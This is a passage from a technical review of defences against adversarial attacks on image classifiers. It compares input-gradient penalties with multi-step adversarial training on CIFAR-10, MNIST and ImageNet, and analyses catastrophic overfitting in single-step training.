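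The $\sqrt d$ growth affects the accuracy of the approximation as well as robustness. In a linear classifier, the first-order penalty is accurate only if the attack changes the margin slightly, and at a fixed $\varepsilon$ that change grows with the $\ell_1$ norm of the score's gradient. A 224×224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image. If the scaling held, the 0.5% budget on CIFAR-10 would correspond to about 0.07% on ImageNet, whereas the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 is 1.6%. The approximation may hold at a larger budget in a network that strong regularisation has already made robust, because the scaling is weaker there.

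### What the matching curves leave open

The most obvious limit is the test budget of half a percent of the pixel range. This is about a sixth of 8/255, the common CIFAR-10 budget, so the match supports the first-order argument at perturbations well below those used in most later work.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also conclude that the first-order term dominates the higher-order ones, but the single curve of vulnerability against gradient norm is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the true gain from an attack were always twice $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, the gradient norm would still predict vulnerability perfectly, and shrinking it would still help. Their second experiment, on images enlarged to 256 pixels, showed a similar gap. They divided the increase in loss under attack by the budget, which would give the gradient norm if the loss were linear. The gradient norms at the unperturbed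 images averaged only about half that value, so the first-order estimate missed roughly half of the attacker's gain.

The budget in that experiment was only 0.08%, which the $\sqrt d$ conversion turns into 0.64% at the original image size, close to the budget of the main test. The factor of two may not apply to the six-layer networks, which had a different design, but it shows that a budget below 0.1% can still be too large for an accurate estimate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the steeper surroundings may explain why multi-step training works better than single-step training in practice, although the main test showed no such advantage.

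All their attacks follow the attacked network's gradients, so they can't rule out gradient masking. A masked network would have small input gradients and resist gradient attacks, which would put it on the same curve as a robust one. Ruling this out would require attacks that don't use the network's own gradients, such as perturbations computed on another network.

The Taylor argument also concerns training images, whereas robustness matters on new ones. For the enlarged images, after about 50 epochs, gradient norms on the training set fell steadily and stopped depending on image size, while those on the test set rose and still scaled like $\sqrt d$. Both the penalty and adversarial training control the gradient only where there is training data, and the expansion gives no reason to expect them to generalise equally well.

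The comparison also depends on when training stops. In the same networks, with little or no PGD regularisation, test classification error kept falling throughout training, but test loss and vulnerability began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs. Two methods could therefore look different only because one was trained for longer past that point.

### An earlier comparison at a budget of 0.3

Finlay and Oberman (2019) described the experimental evidence for gradient penalties as mixed, and the penalties as not yet competitive with multi-step adversarial training. Some of that evidence came from *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which Ross and Doshi-Velez tested a squared $\ell_2$ penalty on small images of digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters (notMNIST). Their network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer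 of 1,024 units.

For comparison, they trained the same network on an equal mix of clean images and FGSM attacks with a budget of 0.3. For pixel values from 0 to 1, this is 60 times the budget Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested, so we shouldn't expect the first-order argument to apply. The penalty also had the wrong form for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. They tried a range of values for its weight $\lambda$ and, among those that kept clean accuracy at 97% or more of its usual level, chose the one with the best validation accuracy on transferred FGSM examples (attacks computed on another network).

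Against transferred attacks, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, and the penalty was generally better above that. The order reversed when the attacker used the gradients of the network under attack. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), a thesis that contains the same experiments, reports that the penalised networks then lost accuracy faster than the adversarially trained ones as the budget grew. The result with the network's own gradients is more relevant because adversarial training is meant to protect a network against the perturbation that harms it most. The penalty also had an advantage in the transfer test because $\lambda$ was chosen using transferred attacks.

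Ross and Doshi-Velez argue that gradient penalties and adversarial training work for different reasons. They found that different MNIST examples fooled the two kinds of network at a budget of 0.4, and that a network trained with both defences did best on house numbers. The house-number result is weak evidence, because to first order adding a penalty to adversarial training just penalises the input gradient more heavily. The MNIST result is more persuasive, but at a budget of 0.4 the higher-order terms that the approximation ignores could easily account for it.

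The experiments give better evidence about gradient masking. Perturbations computed on a penalised network fooled all the other networks equally well, so its gradients were informative. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened predictions, produced gradients so small on MNIST and notMNIST that they rounded to zero, and FGSM left the images unchanged. The distilled network therefore appeared robust to attacks computed from its own gradients, but perturbations computed on other networks fooled it.

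Ross and Doshi-Velez also used attacks that keep changing an image until the network gives a chosen wrong answer. Attacks on the penalised networks often produced digits that looked like the target digit to a person, and a pilot study with 11 people supported this impression. The penalty apparently increased the change needed to fool the network, at least for these attacks.

### A regulariser that needs no input gradient

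*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, a recent MNIST study, compares multi-step adversarial training with a regulariser that replaces the attack search. The regulariser is not a gradient-norm penalty, so the results bear only indirectly on the first-order argument. However, the study uses AutoAttack, a stronger attack than the one in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and reports exact accuracies over a range of budgets.

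A ReLU network is linear, apart from constant offsets, as long as the same units stay switched on. The regulariser measures how much the switching itself contributes to the output. Let $z_\ell$ be the values entering the ReLUs of layer $\ell$, and $A_j$ the linear map plus offset at layer $j$. The method takes the change that the ReLUs make and passes it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed:

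$$\phi_\ell=A_L\cdots A_{\ell+1}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell)-z_\ell\big)$$

It then adds $\gamma\phi_\ell$ to the network's output scores, with $\gamma$ drawn at random between $-1$ and 1, and penalises the cross-entropy between the altered prediction and the original one. For small $\gamma$, each layer's penalty is

$$\mathrm{entropy}(q)+\tfrac12\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_q(\phi_\ell)$$

where $q$ is the original prediction and $\mathrm{Var}_q$ is the variance across classes, weighted by $q$. The formula contains no input gradient, no correct label and no attack budget. A gradient-norm penalty depends on the label through the loss, and so pushes specifically against perturbations that harm the right answer.

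The study measures $\ell_2$ budgets relative to the image's $\ell_2$ norm, which averages about 9.2 on MNIST. The accuracies below are percentages under AutoAttack.

| Budget | Undefended | Regulariser | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relative $\ell_2$, 0.012 | 99.10 | 99.20 | 99.17 | 99.16 |
| relative $\ell_2$, 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| relative $\ell_2$, 0.075 | 88.40 | 94.94 | 96.15 | 96.64 |
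| relative $\ell_2$, 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.150 | 0.00 | 12.57 | 38.42 | 47.76 |

The regulariser matched 40-step training up to a budget of 0.012 and three-step training up to 0.02. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, these budgets change each pixel by about 0.4% and 0.7% of the pixel range, compared with 0.5% in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

The match at 0.012 is much less impressive given that the undefended network gets only ten fewer of the 10,000 test images right than the regulariser. At that budget there is almost nothing to defend against, so nearly any method would appear to match. The exact thresholds also mean little, since 40-step training first takes the lead at 0.014 by a single image. At 0.02 the defended networks get about 35 more images right than the undefended one, which is a real but small benefit.

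The methods clearly differ at large budgets. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.15, the regulariser trails 40-step training by 35 percentage points, even though the PGD networks were trained on $\ell_2$ attacks with a relative budget of 0.075 and the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows perturbations about six times as long. PGD can track how the loss changes as units switch on and off, while $\phi_\ell$ describes the network only near the clean image.

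The regulariser's main advantage is speed, with an epoch taking 12.7 seconds compared with 110.5 for 40-step training. Its robustness doesn't appear to come from gradient masking, since at a relative budget of 0.075 attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than attacks on the network itself. The Householder study did not include a network trained with an input-gradient penalty, so it doesn't show whether that penalty would do worse than multi-step training at the same budgets.

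## ImageNet: why the penalty works with smooth activations and fails with ReLU

The CIFAR-10 match came from small ReLU networks and a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. There is much less reason to expect the first-order argument to hold on ImageNet's larger images at the standard budget of 4/255. A gradient-norm penalty can still come within five percentage points of multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet if the network uses smooth activation functions. With ReLU, the same kind of penalty severely reduced accuracy even on clean images.

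### The objective and the training run

Both results come from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They minimise

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{4}{255}$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss on clean images. The $\sigma = 0.225$ is there because the network receives pixel values divided by their standard deviation, so a change of $\varepsilon$ in a pixel reaches it as a change of $\varepsilon/\sigma$. In pixel units the second term is $1.2\,\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Dividing the whole objective by 0.8 leaves its minimiser unchanged and gives $L + 1.5\,\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, which is the first-order penalty for a budget of 6/255 rather than 4/255.

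The main network was Swin-B, an image transformer with 88 million parameters. It started from weights pretrained on ordinary ImageNet and trained for another 100 epochs, using the recipe behind the best adversarially trained networks of the time (the AdamW optimiser, heavy augmentation and weight averaging). A comparison network started from the same weights and underwent three-step PGD training at 4/255.

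The penalty needed gentler settings, including half the learning rate and a penalty weight that rose linearly over the first five epochs, because an ordinary network starts with large gradients. An ordinary Swin-B has an average $\|g\|_1$ of 3,892, compared with 37 for an adversarially trained one. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the term $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ therefore starts at 61 or more, while guessing at random among the thousand classes gives a cross-entropy of only 6.9. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate made training crash even on smooth networks, and they suspect that this contributed to earlier failures.

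### Accuracy under attack

The table gives the percentage of images that each Swin-B classified correctly under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.19 | 77.78 | 77.20 |
| 1/255 | 0.00 | 72.04 | 72.46 |
| 2/255 | 0.00 | 66.20 | 67.38 |
| 4/255 | 0.00 | 51.58 | 56.12 |

At 4/255, the penalised network keeps 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, without training on attacked images. The gap narrows to 1.18 points at 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255, possibly because the first-order approximation improves as the budget shrinks. But the adversarially trained network was trained only for 4/255, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that one trained for 1/255 might do better at that budget. The penalty wasn't tuned for the smaller budgets either.

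The gap narrows mostly because a weak attack breaks fewer images for either network, which is another reason to interpret the narrowing with care. The penalised network starts with slightly higher clean accuracy and loses more of it under attack. At 1/255 it loses 5.74 points, compared with 4.74 for the adversarially trained network, and at 4/255 the losses are 26.20 and 21.08. In relative terms, the penalised network loses 21% more correct answers at 1/255, 18% more at 2/255 and 24% more at 4/255.

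In tests at larger budgets, using 100-step PGD up to 32/255, the penalised network's accuracy stayed within ten percentage points of the adversarially trained network's throughout, and above roughly 10% for budgets below 12/255. Both networks' accuracy falls smoothly to zero as the budget grows, so a gap of less than ten points means little at the largest budgets.

Fine-tuning with a heavier penalty (weights of 0.6 and 1.4, equivalent to the first-order penalty for a budget of 9.3/255) raised accuracy at 4/255 slightly, to 52.48%, but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The best weights may be so far above the derived one because the linear estimate is lower than the attacker's true gain and a larger weight makes up part of the difference.

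There is fairly good evidence here against gradient masking, which is always a concern when gradients are small. AutoAttack includes a random search that needs no gradients, and doubling the iterations of its other attacks caused errors on only another 0.02% of images. The penalised network also kept 63.59% accuracy against perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% against perturbations computed from its own gradients. If its gradients were masked, one would expect the perturbations from the other network to be more effective.

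### What it costs

An ordinary training step takes two passes through the network, one forward and one backward. Three-step PGD adds two passes per attack step, for a total of eight. The penalty takes five, because the parameter update has to differentiate through the computation of the input gradient. On eight V100 GPUs, the measured times per batch were 0.75 seconds for ordinary training, 1.85 for the penalty and 2.94 for three-step adversarial training, so the penalty takes 63% as long as adversarial training.

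This comparison depends on the number of attack steps. Single-step training would take only four passes by the same count, but it eventually collapsed in the same setting.

### Checks on the released networks

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports AutoAttack scores at 4/255 for 21 released ImageNet classifiers, all tested on the same sample of 1,000 images. Two of the classifiers come from the penalty paper. The Swin-B scored 53.1%, within one standard error (about 1.6 points) of the published 51.58%, and the larger Swin-L scored 55.5%. Because these tests used already trained networks, they support the robustness scores but don't show that another group could reproduce them by training with the penalty.

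Adversarial training had already passed the 56.12% baseline when the penalty paper appeared. That paper lists an adversarially trained Swin-L at 59.56%. On Reznik and colleagues' smaller sample, an adversarially trained Swin-L scored highest of the 21 classifiers, at 62.3%. They chose the networks mainly from a February 2025 leaderboard, so later networks may score higher. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) credits recent progress to larger networks and more training data, and the penalty has not yet been shown to benefit as much from either. The 92% figure is best read as a comparison between two ways of training the same medium-sized network.

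### Swapping the activation function

Earlier penalties had done much worse on large images, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that ReLU was the cause. To test this, they replaced ReLU with GeLU or SiLU in copies of a trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network. GeLU multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and SiLU multiplies it by the logistic function of $z$. Both are close to ReLU when $|z|$ is large, but they curve smoothly around zero, where ReLU has a kink.

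The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they repaired each network with three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned the ReLU version for three epochs. They then trained copies of each for 50 epochs with either the penalty or three-step PGD. The robust accuracies below are percentages under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
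|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU in ResNet-50 raises robust accuracy by about 23 points when the network is trained with the penalty and by one point when it is trained adversarially. With GeLU, the penalised ResNet-50 reaches 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the same share as in Swin-B, so the Swin-B result probably does not depend on anything specific to transformers.

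ReLU failed under a weaker penalty than the one that worked for Swin-B. The training configuration in this experiment gives both terms a weight of 0.5, which is exactly the first-order penalty for 4/255.

### Why a kink causes trouble

A ReLU network's scores are linear in the input as long as the same units stay active, so the input gradient of each score is constant within such a region and jumps at its edge. This causes two problems for a penalty evaluated at the data point.

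One reason the penalty fails with ReLU is that it depends only on the gradient at the image, so it misses steep regions nearby. Suppose the loss is flat at an image, and a kink at a distance of 0.01 starts a slope of 5. The penalty is zero, so the training objective does not discourage this slope, but an attacker with a budget of 4/255, or 0.0157, can cross the kink and raise the loss by 0.028.

The other is that the penalty is hard to minimise. Take one hidden unit with activation $\phi$, input $z = wx + b$ and output weight $a$. It contributes $a\,w\,\phi'(z)$ to the input gradient of a score, and this contribution changes with the bias $b$ at the rate

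$$a\,w\,\phi''(z)$$

For ReLU, $\phi''$ is zero on both sides of the kink. If $a = w = 1$ and $z = 0.1$, the unit's contribution is 1. Lowering the bias by slightly more than 0.1 would switch the unit off and remove the contribution, but the contribution's derivative with respect to the bias is zero, so gradient descent on the penalty does not lower the bias. With GeLU, the contribution is 0.58 and its derivative with respect to the bias is 0.79, and lowering the bias by 0.1 reduces the contribution to 0.50. A penalty on a smooth network can therefore adjust where its units switch. On a ReLU network, it mostly has to shrink the weights of units that are already on, which flattens the scores the classifier needs.

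The ResNet-50 results point to the second difficulty, because the ReLU network failed to learn the task. Its clean accuracy fell to 16.94%. Of the images it still classified correctly, 40% remained correct under AutoAttack, compared with 50% for the penalised GeLU network. If the main problem were steep regions that the penalty misses, the ReLU network should have kept its clean accuracy and then failed under attack.

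Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give a similar explanation. The gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so Taylor's theorem need not apply to the penalty and nothing guarantees that gradient descent will reduce it. This explanation is conjecture, since they tested only the effect of replacing ReLU with two smooth functions under one training recipe. They did not show that ReLU fails at every penalty weight or learning rate, and since the smooth networks were also sensitive to the optimiser settings, a more careful recipe might recover some of the lost accuracy. A further test would be to sharpen GeLU gradually towards ReLU and see where training fails.

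One of their own results may complicate the story. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a penalised PreAct ResNet-18 reached 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training, and had much higher clean accuracy (77.74% against 69.81%). That architecture normally uses ReLU, and they don't mention replacing it. If the network did keep its ReLUs, kinks alone can't explain the ImageNet failure. (The comparison is also a soft one, since the results list a training budget of 4 for the adversarial network, half of what the test used.)

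### How earlier ReLU networks coped

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained ReLU networks without trouble, but their penalty was much smaller. At the 0.5% budget, its weight on $\|g\|_1$ was 0.0025, about a sixth of the 0.0157 in the ResNet-50 experiment. If gradient norms also grow with the square root of the number of inputs, $\|g\|_1$ is seven times as large on ImageNet, and the penalty is about 44 times as large relative to the cross-entropy. When the penalty is small, the cross-entropy dominates the update, so it matters less that the penalty's contribution ignores the kinks. A smaller perturbation also crosses fewer kinks.

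Finlay and Oberman fill in the range between these extremes. They trained ReLU networks with a squared penalty and avoided double backpropagation by estimating the gradient norm from a finite difference:

$$\|g\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2, \qquad d = \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The method computes the direction $d$ with one backward pass, treats it as a constant and takes a step of length $h = 0.01$ along it. The parameter gradient of the estimate is a multiple of $\nabla_\theta L(x+hd) - \nabla_\theta L(x)$, which ordinary backpropagation can compute. On CIFAR-10 networks, the method ran about 50% faster than double backpropagation. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it replaces $d$ with the sign of the input gradient $g$ divided by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of input dimensions, and so estimates $\|g\|_1^2/N$.

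The estimate isn't quite the gradient norm, and Finlay and Oberman count this as an advantage. For a smooth loss, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h} = \|g\|_2 + \tfrac{h}{2}\,d^\top H d + O(h^2)$$

so minimising the square also penalises upward curvature along the gradient. In a ReLU network the difference picks up any unit that switches within the step, which an exact gradient at $x$ would miss. But the control is limited. Downward curvature makes the estimate smaller, so the penalty rewards it. The step is also tiny: on CIFAR-10 the $\ell_\infty$ version moves each pixel by 0.00018, about one forty-third of a 2/255 attack. Later methods penalise curvature explicitly over the whole budget.

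They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with PGD and three attacks that are less affected by masked gradients, and counted an image as an error if any attack succeeded. The table shows the error rate under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the training time.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.1 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 | 5.2 |
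| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.2 |
| 7-step PGD at 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 10.8 |
| 7-step PGD at 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.1 |

At 2/255, the stronger penalty is within two points of the network adversarially trained for that budget, a difference that could be chance with 1,000 images. At 8/255, it trails the network trained for 8/255 by almost 13 points. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as better by about 5%, but at 8/255 this is true only of the network trained for 2/255. That network also beats the stronger penalty on clean images, so the penalty's clear advantage is that it halves training time.

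On ImageNet they trained a ReLU ResNet-50 with the squared $\ell_2$ penalty. Training took about 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 20 for ordinary training. They measured top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. With $\lambda = 1$, top-5 error rose from 6.94% to 10.26% on clean images and fell from 90.21% to 52.79% under attacks at 2/255. Under attacks at 8/255 it was still 95.93%. The penalty therefore helps a ReLU network on ImageNet, but they lacked the resources to train an adversarial baseline, so these results don't show how the penalty compares with adversarial training.

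The network did not break because the penalty was weak relative to the attack. A squared penalty corresponds to an attack whose length is proportional to the gradient norm. That norm averaged 0.27 after training, so the equivalent attack is a few tenths long, compared with 6.1 for a full attack at 4/255. This is only a rough comparison, because the norm was measured on the margin between scores and not on the training loss. ReLU networks seem to tolerate a mild penalty and gain some robustness from it, but break at the strength needed to match an attack at 4/255.

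### Bounds for individual images

To apply their safe-distance condition to real images, Finlay and Oberman needed a value for $\omega(\varepsilon)$, the largest error of the linear approximation, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. They sampled the error over many images and perturbations, fitted an extreme-value distribution to the largest errors in each batch, and took a value far into its tail as their estimate. With this estimate, they could apply the condition to each new image using only one evaluation of the network and one gradient.

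The result is an estimate, not a guarantee, and is sometimes too low. For the CIFAR-10 network with $\lambda = 1$, the estimated maximum error rate under attacks at 8/255 was 55.30%, but the actual attacks caused 58.69% errors. A simpler bound that uses the largest gradient norm anywhere, instead of the norm at each image, was useless for $\ell_\infty$ attacks because it allowed 100% errors at every distance.

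The estimates of $\omega$ still indicate what the penalty does. For $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10, $\omega$ fell from 1.80 in the ordinary network to 0.02 in the network with the stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, the same value as after adversarial training at 8/255. Here the loss became straighter as well as flatter, even in a ReLU network.

### Steeper away from the data

The same thing happened in Swin-B on a larger scale. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss in any direction at clean images. It averaged around a million for the ordinary network, 0.79 for the penalised one and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one. The average ratio of curvature to gradient norm was also nearly the same in the two robust networks, at 2.15 and 2.17.

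With a ratio of 2.15, the critical budget $2\|g\|_2/K$ is at most about 0.9 for $\ell_2$ perturbations, far below the 6.1 of a full attack. Taylor's theorem therefore does not guarantee that the penalty will work at the full attack's budget. It works because the loss is much closer to linear along the attacks than in the worst direction, although the objective does not explicitly encourage this.

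The two networks look almost the same at the clean images but differ further away. On 1,000 images, the paper tracks the loss along a straight line from each clean image to its five-step PGD attack. The adversarially trained network had the higher loss close to the clean image and the lower loss further away. Both networks became steeper along the line, but the gradient norm and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network. Its loss was also less linear between random points within the budget, with an average squared error 2.3 times as large. The paper suggests that the penalised network overfits to the clean images, which would fit with an objective that constrains the gradient only there.

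Evaluating the penalty at different points supports this reading. Fine-tuning the penalised network with the penalty evaluated at randomly perturbed images raised accuracy at 4/255 only from 51.66% to 52.04%. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the penalty evaluated at attacked images raised accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%. The second result is weak evidence about the penalty by itself, because that run began from an already robust network and brought back the search for attacks that the penalty was supposed to replace.

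## Single-step training that collapses at larger budgets

Single-step adversarial training includes a curvature term that the gradient-norm penalty leaves out. This term hardly matters at small budgets. At larger budgets, a network trained on single-step attacks can lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks within one epoch while still resisting the attack it trains on. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

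### A collapse recorded every 100 batches

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM attacks at 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Between the last checkpoint before the collapse and the next one, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. If both attacks move every pixel by the full budget, a cosine of zero means that they move only half the pixels in the same direction, as expected by chance.

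The collapse doesn't appear in a log of the training attack, because the network keeps classifying single-step examples correctly. Comparing the two attacks often enough gives some warning. Pan used more frequent checkpoints and found that the cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. The drop took about 75 batches.

The images became vulnerable at different points in training. Of the validation images that the network had classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image did. These images had smaller clean margins (a median of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest). In a second, independently trained network, the images failed in a similar order.

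### Bending the loss instead of flattening it

The second-order expansion suggests how a network could resist one attack and nothing else. Let $s=\mathrm{sign}(g)$ be the direction of the single-step attack and $C=s^\top Hs$ the curvature along it. A step of size $t$ in that direction changes the loss by about

$$t\,\|g\|_1+\tfrac12t^2C$$

Single-step training lowers this expression only at $t=\varepsilon$. It can do so by shrinking the gradient, which also protects against smaller steps, or by making $C$ negative, so that the loss rises and then falls along the step. If $C=-2\|g\|_1/\varepsilon$, the full step leaves the loss unchanged, but a step half as long raises it by $\tfrac14\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.

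Suppose the budget is 8/255 and $\|g\|_1=20$, so the first-order increase in loss is 0.63. With the cancelling curvature, the loss doesn't change at the full step but rises by 0.16 at the half step. If the gradient and the curvature then both grow tenfold, the rise at the half step grows to 1.6, but the training loss stays the same because it is computed at the full step.

A gradient-norm penalty gives no such incentive, because it contains no $C$. A multi-step attack would find the higher loss partway along the step. The expansion also suggests why small budgets are safer. For a given gradient, the curvature needed to cancel the gain is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so it is four times as large at 2/255 as at 8/255.

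In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) observed the downward bend directly. In collapsed networks on three datasets, the loss had a bump near the clean image and flattened farther along the attack direction. They argue that training against a fixed step size lets a network reduce the loss only in the narrow regions the attack reaches. The contrast with shrinking the gradient is an inference from the expansion, not one of their findings.

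Their accuracy measurements support this account. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that two networks classified correctly at different attack sizes. One network had collapsed during single-step training, and the other had trained on ten-step PGD.

| Attack size | Collapsed, single-step attack | Collapsed, PGD | PGD-trained, single-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17 | 0.19 | 70.87 |
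| 5/255 | 91.33 | 0.04 | 64.14 |
| 9/255 | 58.07 | 0.04 | 50.86 |
| 13/255 | 49.33 | 0.07 | 40.66 |
| 17/255 | 41.18 | 0.04 | 31.47 |

Larger steps cause more errors in the PGD-trained network, but in the collapsed network a step of 3/255 causes far more errors than a step of 5/255 in the same direction. This would be very unlikely if the loss kept rising along that direction.

The one-dimensional picture is incomplete. Teymourian and colleagues measured the cosine between the original input gradient and the gradient at the full step during several collapses. It dropped to about zero, so the gradient mostly turned sideways. If the loss bent only along the attack direction, with $Hs$ parallel to $g$, the gradient would instead shrink, pass through zero and reverse, giving a cosine of $-1$. The loss must therefore curve in many directions at once.

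### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, had earlier connected the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They measured gradient alignment, which is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\,\nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is random noise drawn uniformly from the $\ell_\infty$ budget. If the loss is linear throughout the budget, alignment is 1 and the single-step attack is exact.

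In their run, a ResNet-18 trained with single-step FGSM at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had been solving the inner maximisation well.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters, trained at a budget of 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels. Such a filter barely responds to smooth image regions but responds strongly to random noise, which differs from pixel to pixel. When they set this filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08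 to 0.71.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a network with a single filter. The filter passes over $k$ separate patches of the image, and its ReLU is either on or off at each patch. Let $a_i$ be 1 if it is on at patch $i$ of the clean image and 0 if not, let $b_i$ be the same for the noisy image, and let $u_i$ be the output weight of the patch. The cosine between the two input gradients is

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2a_i\;\sum_i u_i^2b_i}}$$

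For the Laplace filter, the ReLU was off at most patches of the clean image, and noise switched it on at nearly half of those. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted patches, and the ReLU is on at 2 of them in the clean image and at those 2 plus 48 others in the noisy one. The cosine is then $2/\sqrt{2\cdot50}=0.2$. The filter could plausibly also help make the network's loss more nonlinear, since it changes the output on perturbed images but barely affects it on clean ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't identify particular filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

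They also explain why single-step training works at first. They prove that alignment in a very wide one-layer network with random initial weights is at least 0.5 at any budget and close to 1 when the budget is small relative to the image. Their ResNet-18 started with an alignment of 0.85. The single-step attack is therefore accurate at the start and becomes inaccurate only as training changes the network.

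### Penalising misalignment

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to single-step training:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\,\nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

GradAlign is almost the complement of a gradient-norm penalty, because it does not penalize a network with very large gradients if they all point the same way. It therefore does not provide robustness by itself. It keeps the single-step attack accurate, and training on that attack makes the network robust. GradAlign needs no multi-step search, but it requires double backpropagation, which made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training.

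On CIFAR-10, all the methods compared performed about equally well up to a budget of 6/255. Plain single-step training collapsed above that budget. Training with GradAlign did not collapse at 16/255, or in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. At 16/255, it came closer to the performance of ten-step PGD training than the other fast methods did. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at large budgets, and adding GradAlign prevented this at 16/255. On SVHN, the methods began to differ above 4/255.

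ImageNet was less tidy. Plain single-step training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign had nothing to fix. (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did see a collapse at 4/255 on ImageNet with a different training recipe, so the budget alone does not decide the matter.)

Later tests cast doubt on how generally GradAlign works. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, report that it collapsed in all three CIFAR-10 runs at 16/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 33.12% at the best checkpoint and zero at the end. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue, Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1, and none gave more than 8.65% accuracy under PGD. They combined GradAlign with a randomly started attack instead of plain FGSM, which may have contributed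 to the low accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign reached a respectable 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack in the benchmark results that Pan reproduces.

### Starting from a random point

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which named catastrophic overfitting, proposed a remedy that needs much less computation. Its attack starts at a random point within the budget, takes one step of size $\alpha$ along the sign of the gradient there, and clips the result back into the budget. With the recommended $\alpha=1.25\varepsilon$, this avoided the collapse at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

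Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start only moves the collapse to a larger budget. It raised the largest budget that worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Stopping training before the collapse helps, but at 16/255 the randomly started method then reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

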